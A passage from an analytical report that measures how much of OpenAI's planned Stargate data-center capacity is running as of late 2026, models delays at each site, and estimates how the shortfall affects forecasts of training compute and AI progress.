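Confirmed IT power at the seven sites is 618 MW out of 6,721 MW, or 9.2%. The table's "confirmed" column covers six Abilene buildings, with 618 MW of IT power and 882 MW of facility power. The "estimated" column covers all eight, with 824 MW of IT power and 1,176 MW of facility power.

| Compared with | Unit | Total | Confirmed | Estimated |
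|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Stargate sites | IT power | 6.7 GW | 9.2% | 12.3% |
| 10 GW pledge | IT power | 10 GW | 6.2% | 8.2% |
| Seven sites, Ohio and Georgia | IT power | 17.0 GW | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Seven Stargate sites | Facility power | 9.3 GW | 9.5% | 12.6% |
| 10 GW pledge | Facility power | 10 GW | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Seven sites, Ohio and Georgia | Facility power | 22.5 GW | 3.9% | 5.2% |

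The 22.5 GW total uses the lower estimate of 10 GW for the Ohio campus's facility power. *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), from the landlord's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, describes a "10 GW data center" where OpenAI is the customer for 8 GW of IT power. SB Energy also lists 10 GW as the site's total capacity.

The share of capacity delivered depends most on which projects are counted in the planned total. Including Ohio and Georgia cuts the share by more than half, although neither project affects how much capacity OpenAI can use today. Both are also less certain than the original sites. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI signed 17 leases in Ohio for a campus that SB Energy had not yet built. In Georgia, three residents sued OpenAI and county officials over the project on 6 November.

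Counting the last two Abilene buildings raises every share by a third, but measuring IT power instead of facility power makes little difference to the seven-site share.

For the six sites named since September 2025, the share is zero: none of their 5.9 GW of IT power is running. More recent evidence shows construction but no live computing equipment:

- In Shackelford County, Thomas published a satellite image from 18 October and described construction as "well underway".
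- In Milam County, the data-center directory Baxtel still listed the campus as under construction in November.
- In Doña Ana County, contractors put the last beam on the first building's frame in October. The "finished" buildings in local reports from early November were therefore probably shells.
- In Port Washington, Epoch AI saw two buildings about half roofed on 24 July, and half of the foundation for a third.

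### Capacity due by a given date

Most of the sites were due in 2027 or 2028, so a low share doesn't by itself mean that the programme is failing. Crews only began clearing land in Shackelford County in August 2025 and at the other five sites between September 2025 and January 2026. Abilene's first building took 16 months to go from land clearing to running. At the same pace, only Shackelford County would have a building running by the start of December 2026, and that building's 140 MW would raise the seven-site share by just two percentage points.

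Spreading the 10 GW pledge evenly over the four years from January 2025 would also be misleading, because the partners never promised steady progress and data centers produce no computing during their first year or more of construction. An even schedule would put OpenAI at about 4.7 GW by now.

A better measure compares what had arrived by a promised date with what was due:

Delivery rate = capacity delivered by the date ÷ capacity promised for the date

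This needs a promise that includes both an amount and a deadline, which few of the announcements do.

| Promise | Due | Capacity promised | Delivered by then | Delivery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crusoe, March 2025: complete all of Abilene | Mid-2026 | 824 MW | About 436 MW | About 53% |
| Oracle, June 2026: deliver 77% of Abilene | About 8 September 2026 | 634 MW | 618 MW | 97% |
| Oracle, June 2026: deliver the rest of Abilene | 30 November 2026 | 824 MW | 618 MW confirmed, 824 MW estimated | 75% to 100% |
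| SoftBank, September 2025: open Lordstown | End of 2026 | Not stated | None seen | Cannot be calculated |
| Vantage: hand over the first Shackelford County building | End of 2026 | 140 MW | | Not due yet |
| OpenAI and SoftBank, September 2025: Milam County and Lordstown | 23 March 2027 | 1.5 GW, unit not stated | | Not due yet |
| OpenAI and Oracle, September 2025: three sites and the Abilene expansion | No date | "Over 5.5 gigawatts" | | Cannot be calculated |

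The 436 MW is an estimate. If Oracle installed chips at a steady pace over the summer quarter, it had about 212,000 by 30 June, or 53% of the planned 400,000. The first row is slightly unfair to Crusoe, because Crusoe promised finished buildings and doesn't control when Oracle installs chips in them.

The forecast made 15 months ahead was about half right, while the one made three months ahead was almost exactly right. By June, Oracle probably knew which chips were about to arrive. Two forecasts for one campus are a small sample, but they are a good reason to give a company's next-quarter figure more weight than its forecast for 2028.

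The SoftBank promise is the next large test. Cleanview lists Milam County's first building at 300 MW and expects it to open in 2027. If it is the only building running on 23 March 2027, the delivery rate will be 20% (300 of 1,500 MW). Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* changed OpenAI's "can scale" to "will scale", so it is worth checking the original wording before calling a shortfall a broken promise.

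Even that may be optimistic, because the building's completion is still unconfirmed. Data Center Map's *Stargate Milam County* gives a due date of 15 October 2026. SB Energy says on its website that it expects to deliver "multi-gigawatts of data centers by 2027". It had only about 800 MW under construction in September, so to reach even 2 GW by the end of 2027 it would have to start and finish another 1.2 GW in little more than a year.

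### How quickly others reach a gigawatt

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Abilene third among the AI data centers it tracks by IT power:

| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
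| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

OpenAI's rival Anthropic uses both larger sites, New Carlisle and Colossus 2. It shares Colossus 2 with SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Abilene ranks second in computing capacity because its Nvidia chips do more 8-bit operations per megawatt than the Amazon Trainium2 chips that Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists for that site.

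Without the two unconfirmed buildings, Abilene would have only the six that Oracle has confirmed and would fall to fifth by both measures. But that would hold Abilene to a stricter standard than the other sites, because Epoch AI's figures for those are estimates too.

Epoch AI found a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power, which includes xAI's own projection of 1 year for Colossus 2. If the November estimate for Abilene is right, the campus took 29 months, or 2.4 years. That is near the slow end of Epoch AI's median of 2 to 2.5 years, but not unusual.

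These build times are approximate. Epoch AI dates the 1 GW milestone from the first permit, image or company statement that shows it, and by then a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW. The sample is also small and consists mostly of the largest American projects.

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026: New Carlisle in January, Colossus 2 in February, Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia (now listed as Fairwater Atlanta) in March, Prometheus in May and Abilene in July. New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March, according to Cleanview, and Abilene probably did so around November.

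The Meta and Microsoft sites still seem to be short of 1 GW. At the default PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies, Meta's site has about 811 MW of facility power and Microsoft's has about 763 MW. Neither would reach 1 GW even at a PUE of 1.4. Abilene's delay of about four months against this forecast is therefore fairly ordinary. Epoch AI may also have lowered its estimates of some sites' size since 2025, in which case part of the apparent delay would come from those revisions.

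Delays are common across the industry. SynMax, a company that sells data on construction projects, found that developers had claimed almost 600 data-center projects, totaling over 30 GW, would open in 2026. It now expects about 200 to open that year, totaling around 10 GW, or roughly a third of the claimed capacity. Abilene did better than that, but the comparison is uneven because SynMax's original total included projects that had never broken ground, while crews have started work at all seven Stargate sites.

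The Financial Times' count of at least 47 large US projects delayed, withdrawn or refused approval in 2026 is harder to use. It reportedly came from a regulatory-information company that examined only large projects. We can't turn the count into a failure rate without knowing how many projects the company examined. The count also combines projects that are a few months late with projects that developers have abandoned.

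### Whether OpenAI's sites are slower and more expensive

Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-center projects, concluded in mid-2026 that OpenAI's data centers were taking longer to build and costing more than its competitors'. It based this on satellite images, building permits, company statements and other journalists' reporting.

The main comparison is between Abilene and New Carlisle. Crusoe began putting up Abilene's first buildings in September 2024. Amazon started construction at New Carlisle the same month and had seven buildings running within seven months, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025). New Carlisle took about 18 months to reach 1 GW, compared with about 26 for Abilene. The true gap could be larger or smaller than eight months, because DataCenterNews doesn't specify whether Amazon cleared the land or began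 the buildings in September.

Cleanview wrote that when Amazon's New Carlisle site passed 1 GW in March, it had five times as much capacity as Stargate. The comparison seems to be between 1 GW and Abilene's 200 MW of IT power. If the New Carlisle figure is for facility power, Abilene's equivalent is 294 MW and the ratio is 3.4, which still puts Amazon far ahead.

Cleanview partly blames the delays on OpenAI's decision to rely on on-site power. OpenAI's developers are building 6.8 GW of generation, while New Carlisle used the grid. On-site power is clearly delaying the New Mexico site, and power faults contributed to Abilene's shutdowns in its first winter. It is a weaker explanation for delays at Abilene's later buildings, because Epoch AI thought the on-site power plant looked complete on 24 March 2026, about three months before Buildings 3 and 4 were probably full of chips.

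Colossus 2 also suggests that on-site power doesn't always cause delays. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists no grid power there and about 1,300 MW of on-site generation, mostly from gas, with more under construction. The site is now the largest in Epoch AI's ranking. On-site generation can be fast if a builder gets its equipment, fuel and permits quickly, as xAI did by putting turbines across the state border in Mississippi.

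Cleanview compares a typical cost of $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt for an empty data-center building with $19.2 billion per gigawatt for Crusoe's. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, gave the higher figure when speaking to students at Stanford, and it includes the gas plants. A data center on the grid pays for power plants gradually through its electricity bills, so the typical figure leaves them out. The two figures may also use different units. If Lochmiller meant IT power and the typical cost is for facility power, his figure falls to about $13.4 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

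Epoch AI estimates a cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including chips, at each of Abilene, New Carlisle and Colossus 2. It evidently applied the same cost model to all three, so its estimates can't show whether actual construction costs differ between them.

On-site power could still easily pay for itself at a site where it works. Crusoe's buildings cost about $9 billion more per gigawatt than the middle of Cleanview's typical range, which is roughly eight months of revenue at the $13.3 billion a year per gigawatt implied by Oracle's agreement with OpenAI. Waits for a grid connection have reached seven years in Northern Virginia, according to Cleanview.

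Cleanview's conclusion is well supported when comparing Abilene's speed with New Carlisle's. It is less certain for Stargate as a whole, because only one of the seven sites is running and at least two of the others, Port Washington and Saline Township, will use the grid.

### Capacity at the end of 2027 and 2028

The projections below use four sets of dates:

- Abilene has all 824 MW throughout, on the assumption that its last two buildings are running or nearly so.
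- Each Shackelford County building opens six months after the completion date in its state filing, the method used by Epoch AI.
- Milam County's first building, taken here to have 300 MW of IT power, also opens six months after its completion date, on 15 April 2027.
- The other 557 MW in Milam County, the 1,750 MW in New Mexico, the 988 MW in Michigan and the 902 MW in Wisconsin all open on 31 December 2028, the date Epoch AI gives for each campus.

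The "late" cases move every date after Abilene's by six or eighteen months. All figures are in MW of IT power.

| | 2027, on time | 2027, 6 months late | 2027, 18 months late | 2028, on time | 2028, 6 months late | 2028, 18 months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 824 | 824 | 824 | 824 | 824 | 824 |
| Shackelford County, at 140 MW per building | 3 × 140 = 420 | 0 | 0 | 10 × 140 = 1,400 | 7 × 140 = 980 | 0 |
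| Milam County, first building | 300 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Everything due on 31 December 2028 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,197 | 0 | 0 |
| Total at year-end | 1,544 | 1,124 | 824 | 6,721 | 2,104 | 1,124 |
| Share of the seven sites | 23% | 17% | 12% | 100% | 31% | 17% |

The 2027 totals are fairly close, at 0.8 to 1.5 GW, but they could be too low if part of Port Washington opens early. At Abilene, Building 4 had a finished roof in September 2025 and was probably running nine months later. If Port Washington's first two buildings have finished roofs by the end of 2026 and then take as long, they would be running around the end of September 2027. Assuming the site's four buildings are equal in capacity, these two would add 451 MW and bring the on-time total to about 2.0 GW. The utility would also have to supply the power by then, and Oracle would have to supply the chips.

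A six-month delay appears to remove more than two-thirds of the 2028 capacity. Most of that drop is artificial. Four large campuses share one placeholder date, so even a one-day delay moves 4.2 GW into 2029, although their buildings will actually open one by one.

Abilene took about 13 months to go from its first running building to its last. If the capacity due on 31 December 2028 arrives at an even pace over the same period, the totals change as follows:

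| Year-end | On time | 6 months late | 18 months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.9 GW | 1.1 GW | 0.8 GW |
| 2028 | 6.7 GW | 4.4 GW | 1.1 GW |

In the six-month case, for example, the four campuses would finish at the end of June 2029. By the end of 2028, they would be about 220 days into a 401-day period and have 55% of their 4,197 MW, or 2.3 GW. Adding the 2.1 GW from the first table gives 4.4 GW.

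The sites probably won't be equally late. Abilene is finishing four to six months after Crusoe's original target, so six months is a reasonable allowance for Shackelford County. The Shackelford County campus also has its permit for on-site power. Texas's governor-elect has promised to pause new data-center permits, but she said she can't stop projects that already have them, Thomas reported.

New Mexico may be eighteen months late, which is the middle of the range ServerNews relayed. If it is, and every other unfinished site is six months late, the seven sites would have about 3.4 GW at the end of 2028. That estimate may be too low, because Epoch AI had already added a year to its dates for Milam County and Michigan. If those two campuses and Wisconsin open on time, the total would be about 4.6 GW.

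The most plausible range for the end of 2028 is therefore 3.4 to 4.6 GW of IT power, or between half and two-thirds of the seven sites' total. In facility power, that is roughly 5 to 6 GW of the 10 GW pledge. The first phase in Ohio could add up to 800 MW if it also opens in 2028, as OpenAI plans, but SB Energy had not started building it by September.

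## What the gap means for forecasts of training compute

If the seven Stargate sites have 3.4 to 4.6 GW of IT power at the end of 2028, they will be 2.1 to 3.3 GW short of full size. The effect on OpenAI's models depends on how much training a gigawatt supports and how much computing OpenAI has elsewhere.

### From gigawatts to training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model. It can be worked out from a data center's IT power in four steps. For the whole Abilene campus, they are:

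1. Divide the IT power by the power per chip. 824 MW ÷ 2,060 watts gives 400,000 chips.
2. Multiply by each chip's peak speed, about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. The campus total is 2.02 × 10²¹, the figure Epoch AI lists.
3. Multiply by utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. At 30%, the campus performs about 6.1 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second.
4. Multiply by the length of the training run. 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, which gives about 5.2 × 10²⁷ operations.

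The chips perform about half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the same run at 16-bit would total about 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations. The table uses the same 30% and 100 days for other amounts of capacity.

| Capacity used | IT power | Peak 8-bit operations per second | Training compute, 8-bit | Training compute, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Abilene buildings | 206 MW | 5.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 0.7 × 10²⁷ |
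| Half of Abilene | 412 MW | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Six Abilene buildings | 618 MW | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 3.9 × 10²⁷ | 2.0 × 10²⁷ |
| All of Abilene | 824 MW | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 5.2 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Shackelford County at full size | 1,400 MW | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 18.6 × 10²⁷ | 9.3 × 10²⁷ |

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations at 16-bit precision. The full Abilene campus could do about 130 times as many in 100 days.

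With its newer chips, the Shackelford County site could do about 3.5 times as much training as Abilene. A forecast that converts every gigawatt to training compute at Abilene's rate would underestimate Shackelford County's compute by about half.

The results depend on the assumed utilisation and training time. Nesov assumed 40% utilisation, a run of three and a half months and slightly more hardware, and got 4 × 10²⁷ operations at 16-bit from the same campus, about 50% more than the table gives. According to Epoch AI, the length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. A nine-month run would multiply every training figure in the table by 2.7.

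### OpenAI's computing outside Stargate

OpenAI has disclosed that its total computing capacity was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. It rents nearly all of this capacity, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

Epoch AI estimates that the 1.9 GW amounted to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It reached that estimate in three stages:

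- It interpreted the disclosed figure, giving a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power and a 10% chance that it meant facility power. It also allowed for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's own number.
- It divided each year's added power among Nvidia's chips in proportion to Nvidia's sales, with a lag of about one quarter between a sale and a working chip.
- It converted the power for each type of chip into a number of chips. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts of IT power and one of the newer Blackwell chips about 2,090 watts, but the Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

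Epoch AI also made a separate estimate by dividing the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by typical rental prices. The result was 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the first estimate. This supports reading the 1.9 GW as IT power, because if it were facility power, OpenAI would have had only a little over 1 million H100-equivalents.

The two Abilene buildings running at the end of 2025 made up only 11% of OpenAI's capacity. Without them, OpenAI would still have had about 1.7 GW, almost three times as much as a year earlier.

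OpenAI's plans are much larger. Quartz reported that OpenAI told investors in an April 2026 memo that it expected its capacity to reach the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts within a year and 30 GW by 2030. OpenAI also argued in the memo that it was well ahead of its rival Anthropic, so it had a reason to present its prospects favourably.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says the same internal forecast is for 2027, and uses 12 GW at the end of that year as an example. The growth rate required depends heavily on the exact date. To have 10 GW by April 2027, OpenAI would need to multiply its capacity by more than 3.5 each year from the end of 2025, faster than it has ever grown. To reach 12 GW by December 2027, it would need to multiply its capacity by 2.5 each year, slightly slower than the tripling in 2024 and 2025.

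Growth would then have to slow sharply to match the 2030 target. Going from 12 GW at the end of 2027 to 30 GW at the end of 2030 means capacity multiplying by only 1.36 each year.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a figure for its total capacity in 2026. The best available figure comes from third-party forecasts, cited in the same Epoch AI article from May, that OpenAI would have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. OpenAI's spending is consistent with those forecasts. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple the 2025 figure. On 18 November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was tripling each year. But spending is an imperfect guide to capacity, because rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% by May.

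If OpenAI does have 5 to 6 GW at the end of 2026, it added 3.1 to 4.1 GW during the year. Abilene supplied 412 MW of that by Oracle's confirmed count, or 618 MW if the last two buildings are running, so Stargate would account for only 10% to 20% of the growth. Reaching 10 GW by April 2027 would also look unrealistic, because OpenAI would have to nearly double its capacity in little more than three months.

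The 2027 forecast depends even more on OpenAI's other suppliers, and whether they deliver on time is a much bigger uncertainty than whether Stargate does. If every Stargate building opened on time, the seven sites would have 1.5 to 2 GW at the end of 2027, leaving at least 10 GW of a 12 GW total to come from elsewhere. The known contracts include 2 GW from Amazon and the 457 MW from TensorWave that Dina reported, but no public list adds up to 10 GW.

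OpenAI raised the compute budget it gave investors from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The larger budget could pay for more capacity, but it wouldn't shorten a pipeline review.

### How much compute a delay removes

Suppose a developer's computing capacity grows by a factor *g* every year. If everything arrives *d* years late, the developer has on any given date only what it would otherwise have had *d* years earlier:

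Compute with delay = compute without delay ÷ g^d

With *g* equal to 3, a six-month delay divides compute by 3^0.5, or about 1.7, and a one-year delay divides it by 3. The table shows how much these factors depend on the growth rate.

| Growth per year | What grows at about this rate | 6 months late | 1 year late | 18 months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.36 | OpenAI's planned power, 2027 to 2030 | ÷ 1.2 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.6 |
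| 2.5 | Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | ÷ 1.6 | ÷ 2.5 | ÷ 4.0 |
| 3 | OpenAI's power, 2023 to 2025 | ÷ 1.7 | ÷ 3 | ÷ 5.2 |
| 4 | OpenAI's H100-equivalents, 2023 to 2025 | ÷ 2 | ÷ 4 | ÷ 8 |
| 5 | Training compute of frontier language models | ÷ 2.2 | ÷ 5 | ÷ 11 |

The figures for chip sales and training compute come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026. The H100-equivalent figure is higher than the power figure because newer chips do more computing per watt.

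The 5x growth rate is too high for measuring the effect of a late building because it includes growth from longer training runs, which a construction delay doesn't undo. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Dividing 5 by the 1.4 that comes from longer runs leaves about 3.6 for hardware.

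The formula also assumes that all of the developer's capacity is late. For OpenAI, it is better to subtract the missing gigawatts from the planned total and then ask how far that sets the company back:

Years behind = ln(planned capacity ÷ actual capacity) ÷ ln(g)

If the unfinished sites are six months late, the seven sites will have 0.4 to 0.8 GW less capacity at the end of 2027 than if they had been on time. That is 3% to 7% of OpenAI's planned total, assumed here to be 12 GW. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, the shortfall would put OpenAI less than a month behind.

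The effect is larger a year later, at the end of 2028, when OpenAI's planned path would bring its total to about 16.3 GW. A shortfall of 2.1 to 3.3 GW is 13% to 20% of that total and would put OpenAI about five to nine months behind its plan. The delay is long because planned growth is slow by then. At the old pace of tripling every year, OpenAI would make up the same shortfall in one and a half to two and a half months.

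These estimates assume that OpenAI's other suppliers deliver in full and that OpenAI doesn't replace the missing Stargate capacity. They also assume that every gigawatt supports the same amount of computing, though later Stargate buildings should do more computing per megawatt than OpenAI's existing fleet. Based on Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI averaged about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the end of 2025, compared with about 1,240 at Abilene and 2,590 at Shackelford County. The missing share of computing could therefore be larger than the missing share of power.

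Better chips can also partly make up for a delay. Epoch AI projects about 308,000 H100-equivalents in each of the first five buildings in Shackelford County and about 416,000 in each of the last five, presumably because it expects the later ones to have a newer Nvidia chip. If the first five opened late enough to get the newer chip too, the finished campus would have about 15% more computing capacity. That could happen only if Oracle hasn't already bought the older chips.

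A training run doesn't have to fit on one campus. Epoch AI notes that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters each. Shackelford County is only 20 km from Abilene, so the two sites should be easier to link than campuses in different states, although neither Oracle nor OpenAI has announced plans to do so. At full size, the two campuses together could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁸ 8-bit operations in 100 days. If Shackelford County is late, OpenAI could look for a second site elsewhere, but chips at distant sites take longer to exchange results.

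OpenAI can also move computing between uses. In 2025 it split its capacity roughly evenly between research and development and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI found that a model's final training run takes only a small share of the research half, and most of the rest goes to experiments. OpenAI could therefore protect an important run by postponing experiments or limiting what users can do. Fewer experiments could slow later models, and tighter limits would reduce revenue, so a delay might have either effect before it changed the size of a training run.

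The formula understates the effect of a delay if OpenAI wants to finish a model by a fixed date. A building that opens 50 days late would then be available for only half of a planned 100-day run.

### Published forecasts and what they assume

A forecast based on announced dates needs correcting for Stargate's delays because it includes no allowance for them. A trend based on running capacity already includes the ordinary delays of past projects, because late buildings entered the data only when they opened. Subtracting Stargate's delays from that trend would count most of the delay twice.

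*Slowdown After 2028* is one of the forecasts that need correcting. Nesov took Abilene's announced size for 2026, 400,000 to 500,000 chips, and calculated what a training run there could achieve. Comparing this with the hardware used for GPT-4 in 2022, he found that the largest training systems were growing 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

The predicted chip count has held up well, since Abilene probably had close to 400,000 chips by the end of November. But a training run of three and a half months on the full campus could not finish before about mid-February 2027, even if the last buildings opened on 1 November. Spreading the same 160-fold increase over four and a half years lowers annual growth from a factor of 3.55 to about 3.1.

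Nesov's projection for 2028 is more sensitive to delay. He considered it barely plausible that a developer would build a $140 billion training system that year. The system would perform about 1.5 × 10²² 16-bit operations per second, equivalent to about 15 million H100s, or 85% of the computing capacity planned for all the Stargate sites that Epoch AI has profiled. With only half to two-thirds of the sites' power available at the end of 2028, OpenAI could not assemble such a system from Stargate before 2029, and it would have to connect campuses in four states. After 2028, Nesov expected growth to fall to 1.4 times a year as funding stopped increasing. At that rate, repeating the growth of 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years, so a delay of a few months would matter little.

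In November 2025, Epoch AI wrote that if the trend in training runs continued, the largest run in two years' time could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. This forecast extrapolates from past runs and applies to the whole industry, so it needs no correction for Stargate, but Stargate's schedule can be compared with it. On Epoch AI's current dates, Abilene and Shackelford County together will pass 2.5 million H100-equivalents on 8 March 2028, four months after the forecast's date. If Shackelford County is delayed by another six months, the two sites will be ten months behind the trend.

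*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the most detailed study of how slower compute growth would affect AI capabilities. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the horizon at 50% reliability doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

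Whitfill and colleagues start from two assumptions. A model's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and developers improve those algorithms by running experiments that also need compute. Since both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates, the model implies that the two growth rates are proportional:

Future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

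Halving compute growth would halve horizon growth. The researchers checked part of this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which models of different sizes share the same algorithms. Within each family, horizons rose fairly steadily with training compute, though they levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers consider this consistent with the theory but not decisive.

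They then used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows around 2028. With that slowdown, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than on the old trend. The delays would be longer if each further increase in compute also brought a smaller gain.

The study uses projections of spending, so it doesn't use announced or contracted gigawatts directly. The projections are closest to a forecast of running capacity, because OpenAI rents its computing and mostly pays for it once it is available. If they assumed that Stargate would open on time, late campuses would delay both the spending and the compute.

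In this model, a one-time delay of six months to the whole compute path delays every milestone by six months. On the 2028 figures, Stargate's slippage would set OpenAI back by five to nine months. The model's delay from slower growth is much longer, at four years, so whether each new campus takes longer than the last matters more for forecasts. OpenAI's larger spending plan of July 2026 works in the opposite direction, since more spending before 2030 would make the slowdown milder.

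Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) argues that larger projects take longer. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, while building a very large data center takes one to three years and a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors also want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next. Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

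That forecast extrapolates from the value of the compute OpenAI already had, so it starts from running capacity. It also cites Crusoe's plan to finish Abilene in 2026, two years after construction began, as evidence of how long such projects take. Abilene's estimated 29 months are still within the range of one to three years, so its delay barely changes the forecast. A delay of one to two years in New Mexico would support the forecast more strongly, though the campus's size isn't the main cause of the pipeline dispute.

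So far, OpenAI's spending has not slowed as the argument predicts. Epoch AI put the growth in spending at about 2.2 times a year in 2025 and at three times a year in November 2026. The slowdown could still come, because the capacity OpenAI is paying for now comes from projects that began two or three years ago.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a newer study, also starts from running capacity. Its model assumes that the world's installed compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. If all of that compute arrived six months late, research would therefore proceed at 71% of its planned pace, and a one-year delay would halve the pace. A developer that lacked 13% to 20% of its research compute would lose 7% to 11% of its pace. The model also assumes that AI speeds up research as it improves, until the same compute produces ten times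 as much progress. By then, the capability of the models doing the research would matter more than delays to a few buildings.

Forecasts for the whole world are less sensitive to Stargate. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects about 370 GW of AI computing by 2031, and Stargate's full 9.3 GW of facility power is only 2.5% of that. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had estimated 435 GW by 2030. *Compute Forecast* gives a lower figure because it projects that shortages of the lithography machines used to make advanced chips will cut annual growth from 2.2 times to 1.25 times. If chips are the limit, a late building may not reduce the world's total, because Oracle or Nvidia can send the chips to a building that is ready.

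An older forecast, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), also started from chip production and found that a training run in 2030 could use between 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰ operations. At full size, the seven Stargate sites could together perform about 9 × 10²⁸ 8-bit operations in 100 days, just below the bottom of that range. A run near the middle of the range would need several times as much hardware as OpenAI has planned there, though Stargate's delays don't make the forecast wrong.

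### Whether the delays will slow AI progress

Those who expect late data centers to lengthen timelines argue that compute limits both training and research. With fewer chips, OpenAI can test fewer ideas, so its algorithms also improve more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues build this into their model and find that adding human researchers changes little. Halving compute growth would then reduce the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

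The opposing view is that better algorithms and other suppliers will make up for the undelivered data centers. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 3.5 each year, with a very wide interval of about 2 to 37 times. At 3.5 times a year, algorithmic progress would offset the 2028 shortfall in one to two months.

That comparison makes the shortfall look smaller than it is. OpenAI's algorithms would have improved during those months anyway, so OpenAI would still be behind where it would have been with the missing chips. Algorithmic progress makes up for a delay only if the delay leads researchers to find improvements they would otherwise have missed.

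*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, makes a stronger version of the argument. It considers a future in which AI systems do most AI research and improve their own algorithms without additional hardware. Forethought concludes that there is a good chance the need for more compute to run experiments would not stop progress from accelerating. If so, a year's delay at a data center would matter much less. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude this possibility, which is the main reason the two analyses reach different conclusions.

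OpenAI could also rent plenty of capacity instead. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five largest AI developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI can outbid other customers for the rest if it has the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers.

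This reserve won't last indefinitely, and once it is gone, a developer's compute can grow only as fast as the industry adds capacity. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together used 20% of the world's compute and their use grew a third faster than the total, they would use about 80% within five years. The two companies also compete for the same capacity, and Anthropic's compute spending is growing faster, quadrupling each year.

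Substitute capacity can also be late, because other companies' data centers need the same grid connections, turbines and permits as Stargate's. OpenAI can easily replace one late campus by renting elsewhere, but not if most of its suppliers are late at the same time. The delay formula would then apply to nearly all of its new capacity, not just the part at Stargate.

AI progress has shown little sign of slowing so far. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts slightly earlier, even though Abilene was behind schedule by then. Its model uses effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with algorithmic efficiency. The model doesn't track individual sites.

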